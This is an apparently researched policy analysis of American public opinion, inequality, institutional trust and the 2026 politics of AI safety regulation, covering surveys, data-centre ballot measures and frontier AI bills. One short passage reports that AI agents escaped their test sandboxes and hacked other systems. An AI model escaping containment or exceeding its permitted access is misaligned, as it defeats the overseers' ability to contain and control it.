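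The largest of these experiments did change what people wanted. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom saw an invented political statement about automation and AI. Among those who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

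However, the pessimistic statement did not clearly make people more supportive of regulation. Support for constraints on large technology companies, such as stronger rules and breakups, rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one. The researchers also invited everyone to sign a real online petition. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues found that willingness to sign fell by about three points after the optimistic and balanced statements, neither of which campaigners for regulation would use. This finding is narrower than the paper's conclusion that politicising AI makes people less willing to act.

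A personal warning may raise support for regulation more than a general one. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the task they performed most often at work. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Two-thirds of Battiston and colleagues' control group already expected AI to reduce employment, so a general warning repeated what most people believed, whereas watching a machine do their own work gives people new information. Hartley and colleagues think this is also happening in offices, which suggests that demand for restrictions could grow as more people use AI.

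### Slowing AI or paying the losers

People who fear new technology often want to slow it down. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that worried workers favoured slower innovation but showed little extra demand for compensation, less than economists might expect. But most workers viewed new technology positively and did not want to slow it. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* also reports that, among 6,056 Americans and Canadians, those who thought AI would replace workers and harm consumers preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help people adapt.

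Part of the reason may be that people value more than their pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money, and a fifth would keep their job even if guaranteed 120% of their salary to leave. Workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to believe that politics is "rigged", and this link was stronger among those who valued their job for its purpose, company or status. These are correlations, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

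Slowing AI and making it safer are only partly the same goal. A call-centre worker replaced by a model loses her job whether or not the model has passed every test for dangerous abilities. Fear of unemployment is therefore a good reason to support a pause or strict limits on release, but not the safety plans and incident reports that California and New York require.

### What Americans want in 2026

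In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

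Respondents to these questions could call every goal very important without having to choose between them, and about half gave that rating to promoting innovation. The result shows that few people oppose human control of AI, but it doesn't show what people would give up to get it.

Sponsored polls need more careful reading. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a Blue Rose Research survey on AI and the cost of living, noting that the survey's last slide lists the messages that most increase support for Democrats. ITIF is a think tank partly funded by technology companies, so it has its own interest, but its criticism is still a good reason to distrust the wording of such polls.

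### Unfairness or danger

The AP-NORC figures cannot show whether people want control of AI because they fear it or because they resent who profits from it. If 80% of adults want human control and 80% want protection for workers, at least 60% must want both, which is at least three-quarters of those who want human control. Some of them may worry mainly about accidents and others about billionaires with too much power, but both would give the pollster the same answer. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said his main concern was losing his job, then brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*.

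An experiment could separate the motives. Each participant would read one of four descriptions, chosen at random, in which an AI system is either dangerous or safe and its profits are either widely shared or go to a few owners. Participants would then say whether the government should test the system before its release. If support for testing changed only with the danger, the distribution of gains would not matter. None of the surveys described here included such an experiment.

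*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. The choices forced people to make trade-offs. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules.

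The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. Perceived risk also predicted general support for regulation, but trust in technology companies did not, which suggests that resentment of the companies was not the main motive.

This is moderate evidence that perceived danger, rather than perceived unfairness, explains support for regulation. Trust in companies is an imperfect measure of perceived fairness, because a person can trust a company to build a good product and still think its profits unfair. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who perceived the same level of risk. If distrust of companies makes AI seem riskier, that comparison would hide some of the effect of distrust. The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so "safety" may have meant something other than preventing a disaster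 caused by a frontier model.

Separately, Americans care about fairness. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes polling in which a plurality said that every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. Even more wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public, and Trump voters differed little from Democrats. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, in which voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI.

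But companies can share AI profits without any requirement for safety tests. Resentment may not even be the strongest reason people support other remedies. In a poll of working-class voters reported by Common Dreams, the least popular proposal was a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, to fund payments to the unemployed. It still received 69% support, so the ranking is evidence of little more than that voters liked every proposal on the list.

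### Which groups most want rules

The table shows fears about AI alongside support for regulation. The job-loss estimates come from Hartley and colleagues, the figures on pace from the AP-NORC poll, and most of the last column from Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study.

| Comparison | Fear of AI | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Higher earners use AI more at work, and users fear job loss more | Rises with income |
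| Type of job | Expected chance of job loss is 21% in more exposed jobs, 16% in less exposed ones | No significant difference between occupations |
| Familiarity with AI | Expected chance of job loss is 25% for users at work, 18% for others | Higher among people who know more about AI |
| Age | Americans under 30 worry more about the pace than those over 60 | Rises with age |
| Politics | 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say "too fast" | No link with left or right; similar shares of both US parties want human control |

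The people who have lost most so far are probably young workers in exposed jobs, but they do not stand out as the strongest supporters of regulation. Young Americans are more worried about AI's speed, but across the seven countries, older people, who have lost less, supported regulation more. Support did not vary by occupation. However, the surveys asked different questions in different places, and Lundgren and Tallberg compared occupations without measuring how exposed each one was to AI, so a modest link between job risk and support could have gone undetected.

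Richer and better-educated people were more likely to agree that AI needs regulation. But people who combined high income, high education and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. Well-off people may want rules that make AI dependable without delaying it, which would be consistent with their larger share of the gains.

Party affiliation divides Americans less on AI than on most issues. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, but the two parties agree on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They differ more over the environment and competition with China.

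Support for safety rules is therefore broad, and people's view of the danger predicts it better than their occupation does. Regulation does well in polls as a result, but its supporters face the problem Olson described, that large groups are hard to organise when each member has only a small stake. The workers with the most to lose from AI could form a smaller group with larger stakes, but they have no special reason to organise around safety tests.

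### Few votes depend on AI so far

Political campaigns have found it hard to turn fear of automation into votes. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein and others, which found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way offshoring did. Voters may think politicians can stop a factory from moving abroad but cannot stop a technology.

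The main study of AI's effect on actual votes points the opposite way from the research on robots. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar et al., 2025) compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using job advertisements to measure local demand for AI skills. A typical difference in this demand between counties, about 0.1% of vacancies, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points. The paper attributes this partly to moderates who rewarded the governing party for a stronger local economy, and partly to educated newcomers who already leaned left.

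That estimate is surprisingly large for such a small change in hiring. It is several times the effect of Chinese imports on presidential votes, so it may partly reflect other changes in the places that gained AI jobs. The study measures where AI created jobs, so it provides more evidence about winners than losers. If voters were rewarding the party in power, Republicans could benefit from the same growth in 2028.

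Most voters still rank other problems above AI, as Blue Rose Research had found earlier in the year. AI came last of 13 issues in the September poll for Bores's group. That result is more believable than most from sponsored polls, because the group campaigns on AI and would have preferred a higher ranking.

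## How inequality affects trust in the institutions that would regulate

Voters who want AI safety rules have to trust the government to write and enforce them, which is hard if they think politicians work for their donors. AI fortunes could therefore make people angry at the companies but less willing to give a regulator power over them. Distrust of companies can also increase support for regulation, because people who expect companies to cheat have more reason to want rules.

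### Trust in people, government and companies

*Social trust* is trust in other people. Researchers usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be careful with them. *Institutional trust* is confidence in government, parliaments, courts and regulators. American pollsters commonly ask how often you can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Some surveys also cover confidence in major companies.

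A person may trust her neighbours and Google but distrust Congress. Most of the best-known research on inequality measures social trust, or trust in other people, but people often cite it as evidence that inequality undermines government. Trust in government and in companies matters more for AI regulation.

### Inequality and trust in other people

The share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 58% in 1960 to less than 35% by 2003, according to *Divided Citizens*, a working paper from the think tank Demos. The paper attributes the decline to rising inequality. *All for All*, by the political scientists Rothstein and Uslaner, reports that inequality statistically accounts for 59% of the variation in American trust between 1960 and 2002. This is weak evidence that inequality lowered trust, because any two things that trend steadily for decades will be closely correlated.

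Trust varies much more between countries than it has changed over time in the United States. About 60% of Norwegians trust other people, compared with about 10% of Brazilians. Across 43 countries without a communist past, Rothstein and Uslaner found that inequality accounted for 39% of the differences in trust. With a second measure of inequality, available for 32 countries, the figure rose to 58%.

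Trust could also affect inequality. People who trust one another may be more willing to pay for schools and health care that everyone can use, which would reduce inequality. Rothstein and Uslaner think that trust and inequality affect each other, and describe a "social trap" in which unequal countries lack the trust they need to adopt policies that would make them more equal.

Corruption could also produce the correlation between inequality and low trust. *Social Trust* (2020), a working paper on Sweden, proposes that people judge strangers partly by how they see public officials behave. If officials take bribes, the rich can buy favours and people learn to be suspicious. Such a country would have high inequality and low trust even if inequality had no effect on trust.

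Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences. Brown and Uslaner, in *Inequality, Trust and Civic Engagement*, used data on American states from the 1970s to the 1990s and found that inequality was the strongest determinant of trust. They also found that trust affected community activities more than political participation, so lower social trust may matter less for elections.

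*Inequality and Trust in Sweden* (Gustavsson and Jordahl, 2006) uses better data. It combines election surveys from 1994 and 1998, in which people rated their trust in others from 0 to 10, with tax records for Sweden's 21 counties. Comparing the two years shows whether trust fell in counties where inequality rose, and rules out permanent differences between counties as an explanation.

Gustavsson and Jordahl found that only inequality in the lower half of the income distribution reduced trust. They measured this inequality by dividing the median income by the income at the 10th percentile. Their estimate implies that trust would fall by 1.4 points if this ratio rose from the Swedish average of 1.82 to Stockholm's 2.05, though the margin of error is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.5 points. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile had no clear effect. Inequality in the lower half reduced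 trust only among people who strongly disliked income differences.

To deal with reverse causation, Gustavsson and Jordahl used changes in foreign demand for Swedish goods. A boom abroad raised incomes in counties that made the goods in demand but had no obvious direct effect on whether Swedes trusted one another. This method gave a slightly larger but less certain estimate.

Gustavsson and Jordahl cite research by Leigh, who found no relation between economic inequality and trust in Australian neighbourhoods. But *Growing Apart, Losing Trust?* (Gould and Hijzen 2016), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that inequality lowered trust in other people in both the United States and Europe, and that inequality at the bottom again accounted for much of the effect.

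If these results apply to AI, lost jobs and lower pay among people who already earn little would reduce social trust more than large gains among the well-off. But the results don't show that AI fortunes are harmless. The Swedish study compared people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, whose incomes would not change if seven founders gained $20 billion each. It also included nobody who had gained so much so publicly.

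### Trust in government

The best causal evidence on institutional trust concerns unemployment. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (2017), by the economists Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev and colleagues, compared European regions before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Regions that had relied heavily on construction lost more jobs when the building boom ended, so the researchers could study unemployment whose cause came before any change in political attitudes. Where unemployment rose more, trust in national and European political institutions fell more, while trust in other people barely changed.

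*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) found a similar effect for AI in an experiment with about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, who read descriptions of AI as either replacing jobs or creating them. Those who read about replacement reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. Their unwillingness is a problem for the backlash prediction, because people who withdraw from politics do not press for safety laws. An earlier version of the study also analysed a survey of 37,097 people in 38 European countries and found that most saw AI as replacing jobs, and that those who did were less satisfied with democracy.

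The experiment compared two descriptions, so part of the difference may come from the optimistic description raising trust. It also tested beliefs about jobs and did not cover who was getting rich. No study yet shows that inequality created by AI has changed trust in government, companies or other people. Such an effect may take years to appear, because trust usually changes slowly. Rothstein and Uslaner found that a country's level of social trust in the early 1980s accounted for 81% of the differences in trust among countries about a decade later.

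### What Americans did when they learned about inequality

*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports the closest test of whether news of inequality creates demand for government action. The survey experiments were conducted online with Americans in 2011 and 2012. A randomly chosen group entered their household income, then saw how it ranked and what they would have earned if everyone's income had grown at the same rate since 1980. They also read that the economy had grown faster when top tax rates were high, and that the estate tax falls on only the largest 0.1% of estates. The remaining participants went straight to the questions.

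| View | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | 39% |
| Can trust the government always or most of the time | 16% | 13% |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74% | 79% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | 72% |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | 53% |

The information made people much more concerned about inequality but, apart from the estate tax, it barely changed the policies they wanted. The average tax rate they preferred for the richest 1% rose by less than one percentage point, from about 30%. Neither support for food stamps nor the share who planned to vote for President Obama rose significantly. People wanted the government to do slightly more in general but trusted it less.

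Kuziemko and colleagues suspected that this loss of trust had cancelled out some of the extra concern. Informed participants may have thought that politicians who had let inequality grow so much could not be relied on to fix it. To test this, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 899 people in which they tried to lower trust in government without giving information about inequality. They asked participants about lobbyists and the bank bailouts, and whether politicians work to enrich themselves and their largest donors. About 90% agreed that they do.

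The questions reduced the share who trusted the government from about 12% to 7%. On a scale from 0 to 4, support fell by about 0.15 each for aid to the poor, food stamps and public housing. Support for a higher minimum wage did not change. Kuziemko and colleagues point out that the minimum wage requires employers to pay workers directly, so the government never handles the money. They also cite Sapienza and Zingales, who found that many Americans preferred fuel-economy standards to a petrol tax with a rebate because they did not believe the government would pay the rebate.

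This distinction is encouraging for safety regulation, which is more like a minimum wage than a welfare payment. But the evidence for it is thin, because the minimum wage estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one for food stamps. Safety regulation also requires more judgement than a minimum wage, which is a simple number, because an official has to decide whether an AI model is safe.

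Distrust was only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues showed people how the minimum wage and food stamps help a poor family pay its bills. Support for both policies rose, but trust in government did not. People may worry about a problem without seeing how a particular policy would help, which is probably a greater obstacle for incident reports and model audits than for food stamps.

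The estate tax was different because people had badly misunderstood it. In a follow-up survey, only 12% of participants who had not been given information about the tax knew how few estates pay it, and a plain four-sentence description of the tax raised support for increasing it by 11 points. A similar correction might help a safety law that applies only to a few frontier developers, if voters wrongly think that small firms would have to comply. Nobody appears to have tested this.

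The participants were younger and more liberal than the American public, and 20% of those who received the information quit before the end, compared with 9% of the others. Only 145 people answered a second survey a month later. By then, the effect on views about the estate tax had mostly survived, but the loss of trust was too small to distinguish from chance. The main experiment also gave people facts about both taxes and inequality, so it cannot show that the facts about inequality alone lowered their trust. In *What Do Americans Think Should Be Done About Inequality?*, Kuziemko and colleagues call the idea that rising inequality caused distrust of government an "intriguing possibility" for later research.

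### Why distrustful people may want more regulation

Aghion, Algan and colleagues found that distrust goes together with more regulation. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), they compared 57 countries and found that those with less social trust required more official steps to open a business. Social trust accounted for about a third of the differences between countries. Countries where more people distrusted civil servants also required more steps, even though civil servants enforce these requirements.

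To explain the puzzle, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which everyone chooses to be honest or dishonest and may then start a business. Each business produces between 0 and 1 units of output, or 0.5 on average. Dishonest owners also harm everyone else, for example by polluting, and the harm exceeds the most a business can produce. People vote on whether to require permits. If the vote passes, honest officials refuse every application because they cannot tell which owners are honest. Dishonest officials sell permits for a bribe of 0.5, the price that earns them the most, but honest owners refuse to pay it.

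Suppose half the population is honest and each dishonest business does 2 units of harm. If no permit is required, everyone opens a business, average output is 0.5 and average harm is 1, so society loses 0.5 per person. If permits are required, a business opens only if a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official (one chance in four) and the business would produce more than the bribe costs (one chance in two). Only one person in eight then opens a business, and the loss falls to about 0.16 per person. People are therefore right to want regulation, even though half the officials are corrupt.

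If 90% of people were honest, society would gain 0.3 per person without permits and roughly nothing with them. With these numbers, people vote for permits whenever fewer than about 73% of the population is honest. In the model, corrupt regulation can also reduce honesty further, because it lets dishonest people earn money from bribes.

Surveys of individuals support the first half of this argument better than the second. Aghion and colleagues analysed answers to a question about whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, rated on a ten-point scale. People who had no confidence in major companies leaned about 0.2 points further towards government, a small but statistically significant difference. Distrust of other people had a similar effect, while distrust of civil servants had no detectable effect.

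In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to think a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market one, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely. The preference could have caused the distrust, because some people may have distrusted their new government because they missed the old system.

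Aghion and colleagues admit that they could not find anything that affects trust without also affecting regulation, so they cannot establish which causes which. The relationship between trust and regulation disappeared among poor countries. Finland, Norway and Sweden have high trust and strict employment laws, which also fits the theory badly. The number of steps needed to open a shop is a poor measure of how strictly a government controls dangerous technology.

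The model fits frontier AI badly in one important way. Its corrupt officials are useful because the cost of a bribe keeps out half of the dishonest owners who deal with them, and the total harm depends on how many get in. With AI, a single dangerous system could do most of the harm, and the richest developers could most easily afford to influence the regulator. A captured regulator that stopped twenty small companies but approved the largest one might prevent very little harm. Voters who understood this would have less reason to accept a corrupt regulator than voters in the model do.

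These results and the American experiments concern different attitudes and policies, so they conflict less than they seem to. Distrust of companies is associated with more demand for government control, while distrust of government reduces support for programmes in which officials hand out money. Fortunes made from AI could increase both kinds of distrust at once.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

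In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that about six in ten U.S. adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Even so, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far. At least some of these people must want more regulation from a government they doubt can do it well, as Aghion and colleagues' model implies.

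Trust in politicians on AI was still low in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026. Only 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI, Labow reports. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, so at least about 19% of adults must have wanted this while trusting neither party.

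The question was about parties, and people may think better of a technical agency than of the politicians who create it. It was also asked before the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. But the result suggests that neither party has a reputation on AI to protect, which gives both less to lose if they ignore the issue.

Americans also seem unusually distrustful of their own government on AI regulation. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These figures are only a rough guide to confidence in each regulator, because some respondents were judging a foreign power they disliked for other reasons.

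### Which safety rules distrust would weaken

Distrust of government should do the most damage to rules that rely on officials' judgement. The last column of this table is inferred from the studies of trust, because no experiment has compared these policies for AI.

| Policy | What officials have to do | Likely damage from distrust of government |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or fixed limit | Notice a breach and punish it | Small |
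| Public safety plans and incident reports | Check the reports and fine companies that hide accidents | Small to moderate |
| Approval of each model before release | Judge technical evidence and resist pressure from developers | Large |
| Tax on AI companies that pays for benefits | Collect the money and distribute it fairly | Large |

A distrustful voter may reasonably prefer a ban to a regulator with discretion, because anyone can see whether a company has built a data centre, but few people can check whether an agency was right to approve a model. This may help explain why limits on data centres did well in the local votes of November 2026, although electricity prices and noise are simpler explanations. A preference for bans could produce poor safety policy, since a fixed limit is easy to enforce but may soon stop matching the danger. For example, a law that covers only models trained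 with more than a certain amount of computation will miss dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less.

Distrust also gives opponents of a law an argument that doesn't require them to defend the companies. They can say that politicians will use a new agency to reward donors or punish enemies. After an election in which AI super PACs spent $79 million, many voters would find this easy to believe. The argument is strongest against a powerful regulator and much weaker against a rule requiring companies to publish their test results, because outsiders can check the results.

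It is less clear whether distrust would reduce compliance. Rothstein and Uslaner argue that people accept high taxes only if they expect fair treatment and decent services in return. But a tax system needs millions of people to cooperate, while a frontier safety law mainly needs a few large companies to comply, and these have lawyers and face fines. Public distrust should therefore affect compliance less than it affects votes.

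The companies' own trust in the government matters more here. A regulator learns about most accidents only if developers report them or employees come forward. A developer that expects officials to use its reports against it for political reasons has good reason to disclose no more than the law clearly requires, and Anthropic's conflicts with the Trump administration make that fear realistic. An employee who thinks the agency is close to the company may also stay silent, though legal protection for whistleblowers, which California's law includes, partly addresses this concern.

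## When public anger becomes safety law

For years, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that they wanted AI rules, yet Congress passed none for frontier developers. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that few people vote on. In 2026 many more voters started paying attention because of data centres near their homes and accidents involving AI agents. By early December members of Congress had proposed three serious safety bills, but none had become law.

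### Why business does better when few people are watching

*Salience* is how much attention voters pay to an issue when they judge politicians. Culpepper built a theory of business power on it in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of who decided the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He measured public attention to the subject by counting newspaper articles. Takeover law is technical, and few voters care about it. The managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Officials relied on the managers' expertise, and no politician could win votes by opposing them. Managers had much more trouble keeping governments from intervening on executive pay, which newspapers covered heavily and voters resented.

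Private access to ministers helps companies less when voters are watching, because a minister who gives way to a company has to defend the decision in public. Companies can still win, but they need a good public argument or a party willing to take their side. This is consistent with companies helping to weaken state laws in 2025, when few voters were following them, and with the failure of Leading the Future's much more public campaign in 2026.

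Which rule a government adopts depends on more than how much attention a problem gets. John Kingdon studied this question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews about American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found that three things develop more or less separately: the problems that officials worry about, the proposals that specialists keep refining, and political conditions such as who holds office. A law becomes likely when someone brings all three together. The chance to do so, which Kingdon called a *policy window*, often comes after a disaster or an election and rarely lasts long. That leaves little time to invent a solution, so the people who succeed usually have one ready.

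In a 2007 article, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a federal agency to protect borrowers. The financial system collapsed the next year, and in 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Without the crash, Congress probably would not have acted on her proposal.

Kingdon thought that a policy window closes when the event fades from the news, when a first attempt at legislation fails, or when officials feel they have dealt with the problem. His theory is easier to apply to the past than to the present, because nobody can be sure a window is open until a law passes. Still, it implies that the signs of an open window in 2026 would be an alarming event, a prepared bill, and enough votes at the same time.

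### Opposition to data centres

Americans organised against AI companies' data centres before they organised against the companies' models. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says data centres were a "practical non-issue" as recently as 2025 and names higher electricity prices as voters' main worry. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that residents also objected to the sites' land and water use and to the noise of their cooling systems and generators. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres. The state already had more than 200.

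In some places the dispute was much older. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight over pollution that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

Olson's free-rider problem is much milder in disputes over data centres than in a dispute over model testing. The people near a proposed site may number only a few thousand, they know one another, and each expects a higher bill or a noisier street. They can also stop the project through a town council or a local vote, without persuading anyone in Washington. Data centres bring construction work and property tax, but residents have often found these benefits hard to see. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups describe the buildings as "soulless" places where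 "nobody actually works".

### The summer's incidents and Washington's response

In the summer of 2026, a series of incidents gave people a reason to worry about the models as well. Developers normally test AI agents in closed-off computer systems that are supposed to stop the agents from affecting anything outside. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped such systems and hacked others, Reuters reported in December 2026.

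Campaigners used the incidents as Kingdon's theory would predict. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts demanded a strong response. It asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. Campaigners had wanted most of these measures for years, and the incidents gave them a new argument.

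Congress already had dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders to hold a vote on theirs, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator John Kennedy, another Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

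Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had the alarming event and the prepared proposals but lacked the votes. Members were leaving to campaign, the president opposed stronger safeguards, and many Democrats refused to accept preemption in exchange for a federal law.

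The White House offered cooperation with the industry instead. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this approach as an alternative to regulation.

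Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the task force includes the vice president and the treasury secretary.

Some company leaders asked for more restraint than the president did. By late October Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that developers slow their progress. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the proposal but complained that Amodei seemed unwilling to slow down alone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Brockman had been one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

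The companies gave up little by making these calls, since each could keep going until its rivals agreed to stop. But the calls weakened the industry's case against regulation by making it harder for opponents of a safety bill to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of the industry's critics. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the discussion Mills covered that executives' warnings had also reinforced public anxiety about AI.

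### How voters decided the ballot measures

On 3 November, local voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Reports differ on the numbers, and the most detailed count is in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

| Result | Measures | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a limit or a statement of opposition | 27 | 5 full bans, 12 partial bans, 3 six-month moratoriums |
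| Voters rejected a proposal that favoured data centres | 13 | 7 non-binding statements of support, 4 rezonings in one Ohio city |
| Voters rejected a limit | 1 | A review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota |

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) says that over 30 restrictions passed, but voters approved only 27. Hashim linked to an early Semafor report, which counted more than 30 *localities* in nine states, according to the quotation in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Semafor's count is compatible with Ballotpedia's because some places voted on several measures and the tenth state was North Dakota, where the limit failed. The day after the election, Reason gave two exceptions instead of one, probably because the results were incomplete.

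The 40-to-1 result overstates national agreement. Ohio alone held 21 of the votes, nine of the 40 victories were on non-binding questions, and measures were most likely to appear where opponents had already organised. Exit polls are better evidence of national opinion. Large majorities across the country, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

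Polls gave very different figures for how much this mattered to people's votes, mainly because the questions were different. More than half of voters told CBS News that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that less than 0.5% of people in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue. In Buchanan's post-election poll, AI came last, at 1%. A voter can count data centres among five major factors and still rank the cost of living first. Issues also tend to look more important in exit polls that list them than in polls that let people name their own.

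Hashim argues in Transformer that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures, and this seems right. Reason noted that Democrats whose advertising focused on data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats, but this may be because candidates in harder races used the issue more. AI got more attention in 2026 than technology policy usually does, but still little for an election issue.

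### What is law and what is only proposed

No federal law sets safety requirements for frontier models, so the binding American rules are state laws. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing one. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, calls it the nation's first law requiring yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 in 2025. New York's governor now wants to build on her state's RAISE Act.

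*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the administration is, in effect, already approving models before release. The president, who had rejected calls for stronger safeguards in September, was therefore running a form of safety review by December. But no frontier AI statute backs the deadline, and a later president could abandon the arrangement at once. The administration still has other ways to punish a developer, as the export controls on Anthropic showed in June.

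Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
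| Stage | Proposed | Proposed | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can order fixes or a pause | Developer needs approval first | Government can block a release |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards; developers report near misses | A full licensing system | Federal standards, liability for harm to third parties and possible limits on the pace of progress |

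The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Its tests would apply even to models that a company uses only internally, which matters because several of the incidents involved unreleased models. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. This could stop a company from handing all its research to AI. The act's weakness is that most of its measures, apart from emergency orders, would begin only after 18 months.

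FRONTIER has changed the most. Trahan introduced the original version with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, in the summer. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that many Democrats rejected it because it would have overridden state laws. The new version drops that provision, which would have made the bill look merely symbolic five months earlier. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

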